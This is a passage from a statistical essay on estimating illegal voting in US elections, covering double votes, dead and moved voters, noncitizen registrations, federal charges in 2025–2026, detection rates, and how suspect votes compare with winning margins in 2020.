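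### Estimating double votes in 2012

Goel and colleagues, whose estimate of one double vote per 4,000 voters came up earlier, started with about 3 million pairs of 2012 vote records that shared a first name, last name and birthdate. They did not try to decide which pairs were the same person. They estimated how many matches chance would produce and subtracted those from the total:

double votes ≈ (matching pairs − pairs expected by chance) / (1 − chance that two people share a birthday)

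They did this separately for every combination of first name, last name and birth year. In a group of 200 people with evenly spread birthdays, chance should produce about 54 matching pairs. If 57 turn up, the estimate is about 3 double votes. That estimate is unreliable for a single group, because chance typically moves the count by about 7 in either direction, but the errors largely cancel when the groups are added up.

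Birthdays are spread unevenly. More people are born on weekdays than on weekends, voters named June tend to have June birthdays, and many Josefinas were born on March 19, their name day. Accounting for these patterns cut the estimate by about 25%.

The researchers also removed unreliable records. Of all vote records, 14% listed a birthday on the first of the month, compared with an expected 3% or so, because some officials enter that date when they don't know the real one. In seven states, many pairs of voters with the same name and birthdate also shared an address, and the researchers suspected that these were fathers and sons with a wrongly recorded birthdate. Before any statistical modeling, removing both kinds of record cut the apparent double votes by about three-quarters, from 3 million pairs to 763,133, while keeping about 104 million of the 126 million records.

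They estimated that 21,724 of the remaining pairs, or about 1 in 35, were double votes. A double vote appears in the reduced file only if both of its records survived the cleaning, so they multiplied by 1.53 to cover all 129 million voters. This gave 33,346 double votes, with a standard error of 2,652. An earlier method that assumed evenly spread birthdays and ignored changing fashions in names would have given an estimate about ten times as large from the same records.

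### How a clerical error becomes a double vote

The calculation assumes that everyone whose record shows a vote really voted. Charles Jeter, a North Carolina state representative, appeared to have voted in both North and South Carolina in 2004 because his mother had signed on the wrong line of the South Carolina poll book, next to the registration he had left behind when he moved.

Clerical errors in old registrations like his can look like fraud. Goel and colleagues estimated that about 1.6 million voters in their reduced file had a second registration in another state. If 1.3% of those unused registrations, the error rate mentioned earlier, were wrongly recorded as having voted, they would create about 20,800 false double votes, nearly all of the estimated 21,724.

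To see whether such an error rate was realistic, the researchers compared Philadelphia's 2010 poll books with its electronic records in 47 randomly chosen precincts. About 1% of the people listed as not voting in the poll books had an electronic record of voting. At that rate, the national estimate would fall to about 10,000 double votes, or one per 13,000 voters. Philadelphia's error rate may be higher or lower than the rest of the country's, and the comparison could not detect mistakes in the poll books themselves, such as the one Jeter's mother made. Even one in 4,000 isn't a strict maximum, because the method would miss anyone who voted under two different names.

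A more direct test used data from the Interstate Crosscheck Program, in which states shared their voter rolls to find duplicates. Iowa gave the researchers its matches with other states, including whether the last four digits of the Social Security numbers agreed. Two different people have a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing those digits.

Among the pairs with known digits, 1,483 had a 2012 vote recorded under both registrations, and the digits matched in only 7. So about 199 in 200 apparent double votes between Iowa and the other states came from two different people, which is very close to the share predicted by the statistical method.

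### The cost of acting on matches

Crosscheck advised officials to cancel the older of two registrations that clearly belonged to the same person. Indiana wrote a similar rule into law but did not require the Social Security digits to match. The Iowa data show how following Crosscheck's advice would have affected the 25,987 pairs whose digits matched.

| Registrations used to vote in 2012 | Pairs |
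|---|---|
| Both | 7 |
| Only the one with the earlier date | 2,542 |
| Only the other one | 9,430 |
| Neither | 14,008 |

Canceling the older registration would have prevented at most 7 double votes and removed 2,542 registrations that people used to cast a single, apparently legitimate vote. It would have impeded more than 300 legitimate votes for each double vote prevented. The older registration is often the one the voter currently uses because some states record the date of the last change and others the date of the first registration. A voter who moves away and comes back may also get her original date again.

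Some of those voters would have re-registered in time, so not every impeded vote would be lost. The pairs with known digits may also be unusual. But even if double voting were ten times as common as in this sample, the rule would impede about 36 legitimate votes per double vote prevented. How many impeded votes to accept for each double vote prevented is a political question, but anyone who answers it should know the ratio.

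Public statements often mix up these categories. In 2013 Crosscheck reported about 1.4 million "potential duplicate voters" in 15 states, which were records with the same name and birthdate. Goel and colleagues estimated from the Iowa data that roughly three-quarters of these were people registered twice, which is usually lawful and happens when someone moves. Fewer than 10 of the nearly 26,000 confirmed duplicates in Iowa's list had two recorded votes.

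### Lists of dead voters

Noncitizens are rare on voter rolls, but dead people are not, because about 1% of American adults die each year and officials need time to remove them. A list of registrants flagged as dead can therefore be mostly right even when nearly every apparent dead voter on it is an error.

Suppose a roll of 1,000,000 names includes 10,000 people who have died, and a check catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the living. It flags 9,000 dead people and 990 living ones, so 90% of the flags are right. Investigators then narrow the list to flagged names with a vote in the last election. If 65% of the living voted, about 640 living people remain on the list. If somebody voted in the name of 1 in every 10,000 of the dead, about one dead person remains. More than 99% of the people who appear to be dead voters are therefore alive.

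CNN found this pattern in November 2020 when it checked 50 names from a widely shared list of more than 14,000 supposedly dead voters in Wayne County, Michigan. Of the 50, 37 were dead and had not voted, 5 were alive and had voted, and 8 were alive and had not voted.

The number of false matches also depends on how much of the birthdate the records include. Some states publish only a voter's year of birth. If 1,000 living voters share a name with 100 dead people, and both groups' births are spread evenly over the same 60 years, matching on name and birth year gives about 1,700 false pairs. Matching on name and full birthdate gives about 5.

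A careful search leaves very few suspected cases of votes cast in dead people's names. In *Are Dead People Voting By Mail?*, Wu, Yorgason and colleagues (2020) linked death records to the ballots of about 4.5 million voters in Washington State from 2011 to 2018. They found 14 dead people whose ballots might have been cast suspiciously long after their deaths. Some of those 14 cases may be clerical errors or involve two people with the same name and birthdate.

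### Lists of voters who have moved

Moving is even more common than dying. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) treats it as a fundamentally different problem from citizenship because voters move often, while audits have found very few noncitizens on the rolls. Lists of movers are difficult to use, though, because someone who has moved may still be eligible.

After the 2020 election, Matt Braynard and his organization, Look Ahead America, claimed that more than 10,000 people had voted illegally in Georgia while living in other states. They had searched for voters who filed a "permanent" change of address to another state before the election. Three political scientists, Justin Grimmer, Andrew Hall and Daniel Thompson, examined the claim in the Hoover Institution's *In the voter fraud debate, be wary of junk science* and concluded that the method could not confirm a single case of fraud.

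People who file a change-of-address form may be students, caring for a sick relative or on a temporary work assignment, and the Postal Service's online guidance can lead them to call the move permanent. Others file the form weeks before they leave. All of them might lawfully vote in Georgia. The match is good evidence that someone gets mail elsewhere, but much weaker evidence that they have given up their legal residence. The political scientists also criticized the report for choosing records haphazardly and then extrapolating from them as if they were a proper sample.

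Braynard's group replied that if change-of-address data are good enough for officials who maintain the rolls, they are good enough for detecting fraud. But officials use a match to start an inquiry. They notify the voter and give her a chance to correct the record before removing her, whereas people named in a published list of illegal voters get no such chance.

### The survey dispute over noncitizen voting

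Surveys can produce false positives in the same way as lists. *Do Non-Citizens Vote in U.S. Elections?* (Richman, Chattha and Earnest, 2014) used the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey. In 2008, 339 of its roughly 32,800 respondents said they were not citizens, and some of them reported voting or had a vote on record. The paper's best estimate was that 6.4% of noncitizens voted in 2008 and 2.2% in 2010. With about 19.4 million adult noncitizens in the country, 6.4% would be around 1.2 million votes, though the paper gave a range from about 38,000 to 2.8 million.

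Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner (2015), who worked with the same survey, replied in *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys* that a few careless answers could explain the result. Suppose 1 citizen in 1,000 ticks the "not a citizen" box by mistake. Among about 32,500 citizens, that makes 32 people. If 70% of them voted, as citizens lawfully may, the survey shows about 23 noncitizen voters:

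23 / 339 ≈ 7%

An error rate of 0.1% among citizens, who tick the noncitizen box by mistake, is enough to produce the whole 2008 estimate even if no noncitizens voted. The 2010 estimate requires an even smaller error rate. It amounts to about 11 people, who could come from about 22 mistaken answers among some 55,000 respondents if half of those citizens voted.

The critics had evidence that people do make this mistake. Of the 18,878 people the survey interviewed in both 2010 and 2012, 20 (0.1%) said they were citizens the first time and noncitizens the second. People very rarely give up citizenship, so nearly all 20 must have made an error. Another 85 said both times that they were not citizens, and none of them had a recorded vote in 2010. Ansolabehere and his co-authors concluded that the rate of noncitizen voting was probably zero.

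Richman and his co-authors answered in a newspaper reply in 2014 and later in a working paper, *A Valid Analysis of a Small Subsample*. They accepted that some respondents had ticked the wrong box but denied that this explained everything. They argued that the self-described noncitizens who reported registering or voting resembled other noncitizens in background and views on immigration more than they resembled citizens in general. They also pointed to people who had said twice that they were noncitizens but also said they were registered.

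The resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems. The survey listed naturalized immigrants and noncitizen immigrants as neighboring answers, so the people most likely to choose the wrong one may have been naturalized immigrants, who would resemble noncitizens anyway. Self-reported registration is also less reliable than a voting record. But Richman and his co-authors are right that the critics' sample can't establish a rate of zero. Finding no voters among 85 people is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 3.5%, which would be almost 700,000 votes nationally. Noncitizens who voted illegally might also tell a survey that they were citizens, and neither side's calculation would include them.

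The Texas list offers a rough check on the survey estimate. Texas has more than 2 million adult noncitizens, so a voting rate of 6.4% would mean at least 128,000 noncitizen voters, and even 2.2% would mean at least 44,000. SAVE flagged 2,724 people on the entire roll, including those who had never voted. The survey estimates are from 2008 and 2010, and officials may have removed some noncitizens since then. Still, even the lower rate could hold in Texas today only if SAVE missed more than nine in ten noncitizens on the roll.

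## Estimating illegal votes, found and unfound

Even a carefully checked list includes only the illegal votes that somebody found, and the true total may be much larger. Most public arguments include only a count of cases, but estimating the total also requires the number of ballots or voters the count covers and some idea of the detection rate, the share of illegal votes that anyone ever finds.

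### What each kind of count can show

The table ranks the usual sources from most to least useful for estimating a total.

| Source | Numerator | Denominator | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full check of a voter roll | Ineligible people on the roll, or those with a recorded vote | Every registration or every ballot | Too high if nobody checks the flags, too low where records wrongly list people as eligible |
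| Survey of a random sample | People who admit to an illegal vote | Everyone who answered | Too high from careless answers, too low from concealment |
| Prosecutions | People charged or convicted | None of their own, so people borrow the number of ballots | Usually far too low |
| Collection of cases | Cases the compilers heard about | None | Too low by an unknown amount |

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, keeps the best-known collection of election fraud cases. In 2020 it held almost 1,300, which von Spakovsky and Blair (2020) called a "sampling" in *The Double Voting Problem*, though they didn't mean a random sample. Compilers add the cases they learn about, so the total depends on how many cases reach court and how hard the compilers look. Such a collection is good evidence that fraud happens and of how people commit it, but it can't be used to calculate a meaningful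 fraud rate.

In 2014, Justin Levitt, a law professor, looked for every credible report since 2000 of someone impersonating a voter at a polling place, whether or not it had led to a prosecution. He found 31 incidents in a period when Americans cast more than a billion ballots. The Brennan Center for Justice, a liberal policy institute, found about 30 noncitizen votes among 23.5 million in 42 jurisdictions in 2016, according to the Michigan Department of State's *Only US citizens can vote*. That is about 1 in 780,000. Both studies compare the cases they found with the number of votes cast, but they could only count cases that somebody noticed. The Brennan Center relied on what local election officials knew, and officials who have no way to check citizenship won't know much about noncitizen voting.

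### Noncitizens on state rolls

Several states have recently searched their voter rolls for noncitizens. Iowa's figures below come from the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Bird Statement on Secretary of State Confirming Hundreds of Noncitizens* (2025), Michigan's from a review by the Michigan Department of State (2025), and Montana's from the Montana Secretary of State's *Federal government review confirms 23 Montana voter records in non-citizen status*. Declare's *Non-citizen Voter Roll Investigation* gives the sizes of the Iowa and Montana rolls. The fullest account is the Utah Office of the Lieutenant Governor's *Utah Voter Registration Citizenship Review* (2026). For Georgia, state auditors counted the registrations (WSB-TV's *Georgia voter rolls more than 99.9% accurate, 407 potential non-citizens cast ballots*), and the number of voters comes from the Georgia Secretary of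 State's *State Audit Proves Georgia is National Leader in Clean Voter Lists* (2026).

| State and date | Size of roll | Noncitizens registered | Noncitizens who voted | Elections covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa, March 2025 | about 2.1 million | 277 confirmed | 35 | November 2024 |
| Michigan, April 2025 | 7.2 million | not published | 16 apparent | November 2024 |
| Montana, March 2026 | about 800,000 | 23 apparent | not published (nearly 150 ballots) | any |
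| Utah, May 2026 | 2.07 million | 27 confirmed, 25 likely | 13 confirmed, 9 likely | any |
| Georgia, September 2026 | 7.9 million | about 2,570 potential | 432 potential | since 1996 |

Only Iowa and Michigan counted votes in a single election, so only their figures can be divided by the ballots in that election. Iowans cast more than 1.6 million ballots in November 2024, according to AP's *Iowa review finds 35 noncitizens voted last fall*, so the 35 identified as coming from noncitizens were about 1 in 46,000. Michigan's 16, including one that officials had found before the state's review began, were about 1 in 360,000 of its 5.7 million ballots. Iowa's rate is about eight times Michigan's, which may reflect a real difference, but the two states also searched differently.

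Iowa checked only part of its voter roll. According to KJAN's *Iowa Secretary of State’s audit of voter registration lists*, officials started with 2,186 people who had told the state's transportation department that they were not citizens, and used SAVE to confirm 277 of them as noncitizens. Michigan compared all its active voters with its driving records. Both methods would miss a noncitizen who had passed as a citizen when getting a driver's license.

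A noncitizen can be registered to vote through no fault of her own. Georgia's auditors found that license clerks had sometimes entered work permits as US birth certificates, and they attributed most of the noncitizen registrations to such errors. In Utah, 14 of the 27 confirmed noncitizens had ticked "No" beside the statement that they were citizens, and the state registered them anyway. If one of them voted, the vote was illegal, but it may not have been voter fraud, which requires the voter to know that she is breaking the law.

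In 2024 the Georgia secretary of state's office found 20 noncitizens on the roll, nine of whom had voted, Groves reported. By September 2026 the office was counting 432 potential noncitizens who had voted. Most of the increase must have come from a wider search, since the newer count goes back to 1996 and uses SAVE and the auditors' work. Some of it came from a looser standard, because the 432 are only "potential" noncitizens. If flags on Georgia voters were wrong as often as those in Maricopa County, where 52 of 60 flagged people were citizens, only about 58 of the 432 would be noncitizens.

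Some summaries combine dead registrants and noncitizens, which should be counted separately. Lucas (2026), in *10 States Checked Their Voter Rolls With a DHS Database*, wrote that 25 states had identified "hundreds of thousands of dead people and noncitizens" on their rolls. Georgia's share of the federal findings, published in the Georgia State Election Board's *DHS Report* (2026), was 42,776 dead registrants and 2,549 noncitizens, so 94% were dead. Groves reported that only about 150 of the noncitizens had ever voted. Many other states have released nothing, as OPB noted in 2025, so there is no comparable national count.

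### The federal search of 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump's second administration has searched for illegal voters on a larger scale than any earlier government. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assigned hundreds of agents to review tens of thousands of voter records and knock on the doors of people they suspected, according to the New York Times report *Trump Effort to Prove Rampant Noncitizen Voting Leads to Few Charges* (Ngo, 2026). DHS also planned a surge in nine states from September to mid-October 2026, according to *The hunt for noncitizen Georgia voters yields few results* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026).

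On November 2, 2026, the day before the midterms, the Justice Department (2026) said it had charged 239 people with offenses related to voting fraud since the administration began. Ngo gave the figure as about 236. The pace of charges had risen sharply. ABC News reported that in late September the department had put the number charged with unlawful voting and registration at 70. In November the department said it had charged 195 noncitizens in the previous nine weeks. Fifield and Elkind (2026) published their investigation, *How Trump’s unprecedented effort to prosecute noncitizen voters fell apart*, in August, before most of these charges.

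The figure of 239 counts people rather than votes. Some are accused only of registering, and several of lying about their voting history when they applied for citizenship. Others allegedly voted many times, including a green card holder in North Carolina whom prosecutors accuse of voting in nine general elections and nine primaries since 2008, according to Rahman (2026), in *US takes mass action on election related crimes ahead of midterms*. Green card holders, who live in the country legally but may not vote in federal elections, also made up most of the first 70 defendants, according to Nissenbaum (2026), in *An Indian grandfather who cast a ballot in Texas*. Of the last 63, four were in the country illegally.

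These are charges, not convictions, and some cases will fail. Georgia's State Election Board dismissed one case after the accused man's wife told investigators he had sent his naturalization certificate to county officials in October 2020.

Even if all 239 defendants are guilty, that is one for every 660,000 ballots in the 2024 general election. The rate of charges per ballot is probably lower, because the charges cover votes in several elections. But how close that rate is to the rate of illegal voting depends on how many illegal votes the search missed.

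### The case that most fraud goes unseen

The journalist John Fund and Hans von Spakovsky of the Heritage Foundation have argued for years, most fully in *Who's Counting?* (2012), that prosecutions are a poor measure of fraud. A voter who successfully impersonates someone else leaves an ordinary-looking signature in the poll book, and nobody has a reason to look at it unless the real voter turns up later. Prosecutors also have more serious crimes to deal with and rarely consider a single illegal vote worth a trial.

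Von Spakovsky and Blair added that officials often learn about noncitizen voters only by luck. Virginia removed 5,556 noncitizens from its rolls, about a third of whom had already voted, but these people had identified themselves to election officials, so the count would miss noncitizens who kept quiet. Von Spakovsky and Blair also wrote that some states did not act on reports of possible double voters.

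Fund also pointed to a direct test in 2013, when New York City's Department of Investigation sent undercover investigators to polling places to vote in the names of people who had died, moved away or gone to jail. Poll workers let them vote in 61 of 63 attempts. If 3% of attempts fail at the check-in table and no real voter will appear to complain, few cases would be found whether impersonation was common or rare.

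Recent events support part of this argument. Rahman reported that Heritage's database had 24 cases of noncitizen voting from 2003 through 2023. The Justice Department then charged eight times as many noncitizens in nine weeks. Noncitizens did not suddenly take up voting in September 2026, so the difference must come mostly from how hard the government looked, and anyone who used to cite the 24 cases as a measure of the problem was wrong to do so. (The 24 were cases Heritage considered proven, so the comparison with charges is not exact.)

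Political scientist Lorraine Minnite gave the best-known reply in *The Politics of Voter Fraud* (2007). The Justice Department had made election fraud a priority in 2002, yet federal records showed only 24 people convicted of or pleading guilty to illegal voting between 2002 and 2005. Minnite also searched state court proceedings and newspaper coverage and found very little fraud. Her work is good evidence that people were looking for fraud, but weaker evidence that they looked hard enough, because a larger search has since found more cases.

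Levitt replied in *The Truth About Voter Fraud* (2007) that people have little motive to vote illegally in a federal election, since they risk five years in prison and a $10,000 fine to gain one extra vote for a candidate. A noncitizen also risks deportation. This is a reason to expect a low rate of illegal voting even where nobody checks. But it doesn't apply to people who think they are allowed to vote, and the Utah forms suggest that a fair number of noncitizens on the rolls may have thought so.

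The argument that fraud goes undetected gives no estimate of how much fraud occurs. It would explain the small number of cases equally well if hidden fraud amounted to 1,000 votes or 1 million. It is a good reason to distrust counts of prosecutions, but a claim of widespread fraud needs separate evidence that the hidden part is large.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on prosecutors

One way around the problem is to ask people about their own conduct without making them confess. John Ahlquist, Kenneth Mayer and Simon Jackman did this for the 2012 election in *Alien Abduction and Voter Impersonation in the 2012 U.S. General Election* (2014), using a method called a list experiment. Researchers randomly split a sample in two. One half sees a list of harmless activities and says how many of them they did, without saying which. The other half sees the same list plus the sensitive item, here voting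 under somebody else's name. Nobody's answer reveals whether he did it, but the averages do:

share who did it = average count with the sensitive item − average count without it

If the two averages were 1.52 and 1.50, the estimate would be 2%. Ahlquist and his colleagues found no sign of widespread impersonation. The share of people who reported it was indistinguishable from the share who reported being abducted by aliens. Alien abduction is a sensible control because careless answers inflate both estimates, and almost everybody agrees that its true rate is zero.

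The method is too imprecise to measure rare events. With 1,500 people in each half, and counts that typically vary by about one item from person to person, the estimate has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points. It could rule out a claim that one voter in ten is an impostor, but not a claim that one in a thousand is. Detecting a rate of one in a thousand would take about 8 million people in each half. The experiment also counts people rather than ballots, so a campaign worker who filled in 500 ballots would barely affect the estimate.

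Researchers can detect much lower rates of illegal voting by comparing voting records with other records, without relying on confessions or prosecutions. Goel and colleagues used this method to estimate double voting, and another search used it to find 14 suspicious cases of votes recorded for dead people in Washington State.

The Michigan Office of the Auditor General (2026) did something similar with 19.7 million votes from 15 elections between August 2022 and February 2026. It found 2,582 votes in the names of people who had died before the election. Nearly all of these people could have voted before they died. Of the 2,553 absentee voters, 2,537 died within 40 days of the election, when they could already have received and returned a ballot. All 24 early voters died within 10 days of the election, which is how long early voting can last.

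That leaves 16 absentee votes and 5 on Election Day, or about 1 in 940,000. Some of the 21 may be errors, since the auditors matched on name and birthdate, and clerks have sometimes marked living people as dead. The number could also be too low, because a relative might have filled in some of the other absentee ballots after the voter died, as happened in Georgia, and the check covered only voters the state had already marked as deceased.

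### Dividing by the detection rate

If a search finds a known share of illegal votes, the total follows from simple division:

total illegal votes = cases found ÷ detection rate

Iowa found 35 noncitizen votes. If its search caught half of all such votes, the total is 35 ÷ 0.5 = 70, and if it caught 1 in 100, the total is 3,500. The last column of the table assumes that Iowa's rate of found cases held for all 158 million ballots in the 2024 election.

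| Assumed detection rate | Iowa | Michigan | United States, at Iowa's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35 | 16 | 3,500 |
| 50% | 70 | 32 | 6,900 |
| 10% | 350 | 160 | 35,000 |
| 1% | 3,500 | 1,600 | 350,000 |
| 0.1% | 35,000 | 16,000 | 3.5 million |

The estimated number of illegal votes changes little with the assumed detection rate when that rate is high, but greatly when it is low. For Iowa, assuming that 40% of illegal votes were caught instead of 50% adds 18 votes to the estimate, while assuming 0.1% instead of 0.2% adds 17,500. At Michigan's rate of found cases, the figures in the national column would be about one-eighth as large.

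If millions of noncitizens voted in 2024, Iowa's search must have missed about 999 in every 1,000. The search would miss noncitizens who have no license or who passed as citizens when they got one. Some surely exist, but it's hard to see how they could outnumber the rest by 1,000 to 1, since license applicants generally have to show documents. A total of 3.5 million would also mean that roughly one in six adult noncitizens in the country had voted.

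Researchers can sometimes estimate the detection rate instead of guessing it. Of Georgia's 432 potential noncitizen voters, the state's earlier citizenship audits had already caught 204. If all 432 are noncitizens, those audits caught at most 47% of noncitizen voters, and less if the newer search also missed some. Any citizens among the 432 could move that figure in either direction.

Two independent searches allow a better estimate. Suppose one finds 40 illegal votes and the other finds 50, with 20 on both lists. The first search found 20 of the second one's 50, so its detection rate is about 40%. The total is therefore about 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100, which leaves about 30 illegal votes on neither list. Biologists count fish in much the same way, by tagging some and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in the next catch. The method underestimates the total when the same people are easy for both searches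 to find, as they would be if both searches relied on driver's license records.

Utah allows a different check, because it published the number of registrations it could not resolve. Officials started with 2,069,640 records and confirmed most of them automatically. Among the difficult ones that remained, they settled 5,711 by hand, and 52 of those turned out to be confirmed or likely noncitizens, 22 of whom had voted. Another 5,007 stayed unconfirmed. If noncitizen voters were as common among the unconfirmed as among the settled records, there would be about 19 more:

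5,007 × 22 / 5,711 ≈ 19

The total would then be about 41, and Utah's detection rate about 54%. The unconfirmed records could well be different, since officials had more trouble with them. In the extreme case, if all 4,165 unconfirmed registrants with a voting history were noncitizens, the detection rate would be 0.5%. But 2,936 of the 5,007 gave a US birthplace, and about 2,000 of the records are so old that they lacked the details an automated check needs. A total in the dozens seems much more likely than one in the thousands. Neither total includes noncitizens whom the driver's license database wrongly lists as citizens.

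### What zero cases in a random sample can rule out

Dividing by the detection rate is no use when a search finds nothing, since zero divided by anything is zero. If the search was a random sample, there is another way to set a limit. When a fraction p of all votes is illegal, the chance that n randomly chosen votes are all legal is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a simple rule:

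95% upper bound ≈ 3/n

If investigators check 1,000 random voters and all of them are eligible, the rate of ineligible voters is probably below 3 in 1,000. Across 158 million ballots, that limit still allows for up to 474,000 illegal votes. Lowering the limit to 1,580 votes would take 300,000 random checks that found no ineligible voters.

The limit also depends on the detection rate, the share of illegal votes the check would catch. In general, the limit is 3/(n × detection rate), so if the check would catch only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

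Michigan's auditors found 18,523 registered voters whom the state's driver records listed as noncitizens, picked 25 at random, and had the state run them through SAVE. Nine were noncitizens, and none of the nine had voted since the start of 2022.

The best estimate is therefore that 36% of the 18,523, or about 6,700 people, were noncitizens on the roll, with a 95% range of roughly 3,300 to 10,600. The auditors found no noncitizen voters in 25 checks, which gives an upper bound of 3/25, or 12%, or about 2,200 people. Their sample therefore can't show whether no noncitizens voted in Michigan or 2,000 did.

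The state's review is more informative on that point, because it compared every active voter with the driving records and found 15 apparent noncitizens who had voted in November 2024. The two results are compatible, since if 15 of the 18,523 had voted, a random sample of 25 would miss all of them 98% of the time. A larger sample would help, and with SAVE available it wouldn't be expensive. If a random sample of 1,000 of the 18,523 had included no noncitizen voters, the limit would have fallen to about 56 people.

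### When finding little means there was little

Some people say there is no evidence of widespread fraud, and others reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Who is right depends on how likely the search was to find fraud. Finding nothing is strong evidence against fraud if the search would probably have exposed it. If nobody looked, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind.

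Suppose 1,000 people voted illegally, each acting alone, and each had a 1% chance of being found. We would expect to find 10 cases, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 23,000, so an empty search would practically rule out fraud on that scale. If each had only a 0.1% chance of being found, the chance of finding none would be 37%, and an empty search would reduce the odds of such fraud by less than a factor of three.

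This also limits what can be concluded from the New York test. Poll workers stopped only 2 of 63 impostors. But at that rate, they would have stopped about 32 of 1,000 real impostors using the same method, and the chance of stopping none would be far below one in a billion. A small fraud could easily get past such a weak safeguard, but a large one would be hard to hide if someone recorded the failed attempts.

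The calculation assumes that each person involved is caught or missed independently of the others. A single organizer who fills in 1,000 absentee ballots may be caught for all of them or none, so the chance of finding nothing doesn't depend on how many he fills in. An organizer usually needs helpers, any of whom might talk, but a small group could stay hidden.

The federal search led to charges against 239 people. That count is evidence that noncitizen voting is rare only if the search would have found more cases had it been common. Suppose 100,000 noncitizens had voted in recent elections. If 1 in 100 of them had been charged, the search would have produced 1,000 defendants. A total of 239 would mean that only about 1 in 400 was charged.

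The count of charges makes hundreds of thousands of noncitizen votes look unlikely, but it can't rule out tens of thousands. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge, and they must be able to prove that a particular person was not a citizen on the day of the vote. Many states did not hand over detailed voter data. Charges were also still rising quickly in the week of the election, so the search had not run out of cases.

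The roll checks from the same effort are stronger evidence. According to Lucas, 25 states had run more than 68 million registrations through SAVE, which doesn't require a prosecutor's time or proof of intent. SAVE flagged fewer than 2 in 10,000 of the voters it checked, and at least a fifth of those flagged were citizens. Noncitizens could be common on those rolls only if SAVE wrongly confirmed most of them as citizens. The checks are weaker evidence about states that didn't take part, including California, where noncitizens may be more common on the rolls. The rate may not be the same everywhere. In Michigan, the auditors' sample implies that about 8 in 10,000 registrants were noncitizens, several times the share that SAVE flagged elsewhere, though very few of them seem to have voted.

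The 239 charges and the 68 million checks are not evidence for or against other kinds of fraud. An agent comparing voter rolls with immigration files would not notice a campaign worker who had altered citizens' absentee ballots, or an official who had changed a total. Finding those kinds of fraud requires examining the ballots, envelopes and totals themselves.

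## Comparing suspect votes with the margin and auditing the count

Illegal votes can show that the wrong candidate won only if their number is large compared with the margin. Most claims of a stolen election that rest on illegal voters fail this test, even when some of the illegal votes are real. Claims that somebody corrupted the count need a different test, usually a check of the paper ballots.

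### How many illegal votes would reverse a result

Let s be the share of illegal votes that went to the winner, and assume that the rest went to the runner-up. If there were N illegal votes, the winner gained sN and the runner-up gained (1 − s)N, so together they added (2s − 1)N to the winner's lead. Removing them all would erase a margin of M votes if there were this many:

N = M ÷ (2s − 1)

If the winner led by 10,000 votes and received 80% of the illegal votes, it would take 10,000 ÷ 0.6, or about 16,700, illegal votes to account for the margin. If investigators know of 40 cases, they would have to have caught only about 1 in 400 for fraud to have decided the race. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

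| Share of illegal votes for the winner | Illegal votes needed to erase a 10,000-vote margin | Share found, if 40 cases are known |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 in 250 |
| 90% | 12,500 | 1 in 313 |
| 80% | 16,700 | 1 in 417 |
| 60% | 50,000 | 1 in 1,250 |
| 55% | 100,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 50% | No number is enough | |

People who compare illegal votes with a margin usually assume, without saying so, that all of those votes went to the winner, as in the top row. This is the right assumption for showing that a result is safe, because it makes the result as easy as possible to overturn, but it is the wrong one for showing that a result is false, because illegal voters rarely all prefer the same candidate. If fewer than half of them chose the winner, removing their votes would increase the winner's lead.

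Fraud in the count can erase a lead with fewer votes than the lead itself, because an official who switches a vote from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two. Switching 5,000 votes would erase a lead of 10,000.

### How many people would have to stay silent

The number of people involved depends on how many votes each can corrupt. The next table uses the 16,700 votes from the example and, for illustration, a 1% chance that each participant is caught or confesses, independently of the others.

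| Illegal votes per participant | Participants | Chance that nobody is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,700 | practically zero |
| 10 | 1,670 | about 1 in 20 million |
| 100 | 167 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 17 | 84% |

A plot by 17 people could plausibly stay hidden, unlike one involving 1,670, but each of the 17 would have to corrupt 1,000 ballots. Few people outside election offices and absentee-ballot campaigns have access to that many.

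Voters who cheat alone have no accomplices who could expose them, so it is easier to believe that most would go unnoticed. But without coordination, it is hard to explain why 80% or 90% of them would favor the same candidate. If they split 55 to 45, the number needed to offset a 10,000-vote margin rises to 100,000.

One person who reprogrammed vote-counting equipment could in principle change thousands of votes without help. Asking how many people would have to stay silent can't rule out that kind of fraud, which is the main reason to audit the paper ballots.

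### The disputed states of 2020

For *Far too little vote fraud to tip election to Trump, AP finds* (2021), Associated Press reporters looked for every potential case of voter fraud in the six battleground states where Trump disputed his defeat. They found fewer than 475 among 25.5 million ballots cast for president. Biden won the six states (Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin) by a combined 311,257 votes, so the cases amounted to about 0.15% of his margin. Some of the suspect votes were not for Biden, and in most cases officials had not counted the ballot.

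The combined margin makes the result look safer than it was, because Trump did not need all six states. He lost Arizona by 10,457 votes, Georgia by 11,779 and Wisconsin by 20,682, a total of 42,918. Winning those three states would have produced a 269–269 tie in the Electoral College. The House of Representatives would then have chosen the president, with one vote per state delegation, and Republicans controlled most of the delegations.

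The conclusion still holds against that number. If all 475 cases had been counted votes for Biden in those three states, they would have equaled 1.1% of the margin. If 80% of illegal votes went to Biden, there would have had to be about 71,500 of them for their removal to reverse the three results, and officials and reporters would have found only 1 in 150.

The Associated Press counted the most cases in Arizona, 198, or 1.9% of Biden's margin there. The vast majority were in Pima County, which casts about 15% of the state's votes. This is probably because Pima's officials readily refer suspicious ballots to prosecutors, which suggests that other counties had cases that nobody referred. But if all 198 were from Pima and the whole state had the same rate, Arizona would have had about 1,300 cases, an eighth of the margin.

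Electionline's *AP review of voter fraud in 6 states finds very little* reports that nearly every case involved one person acting alone and that the review found no collusion to rig the vote. The reporters relied largely on what officials had noticed, so the findings are good evidence against a large, clumsy scheme but weaker evidence against a small, careful one.

### When a handful of votes could decide a race

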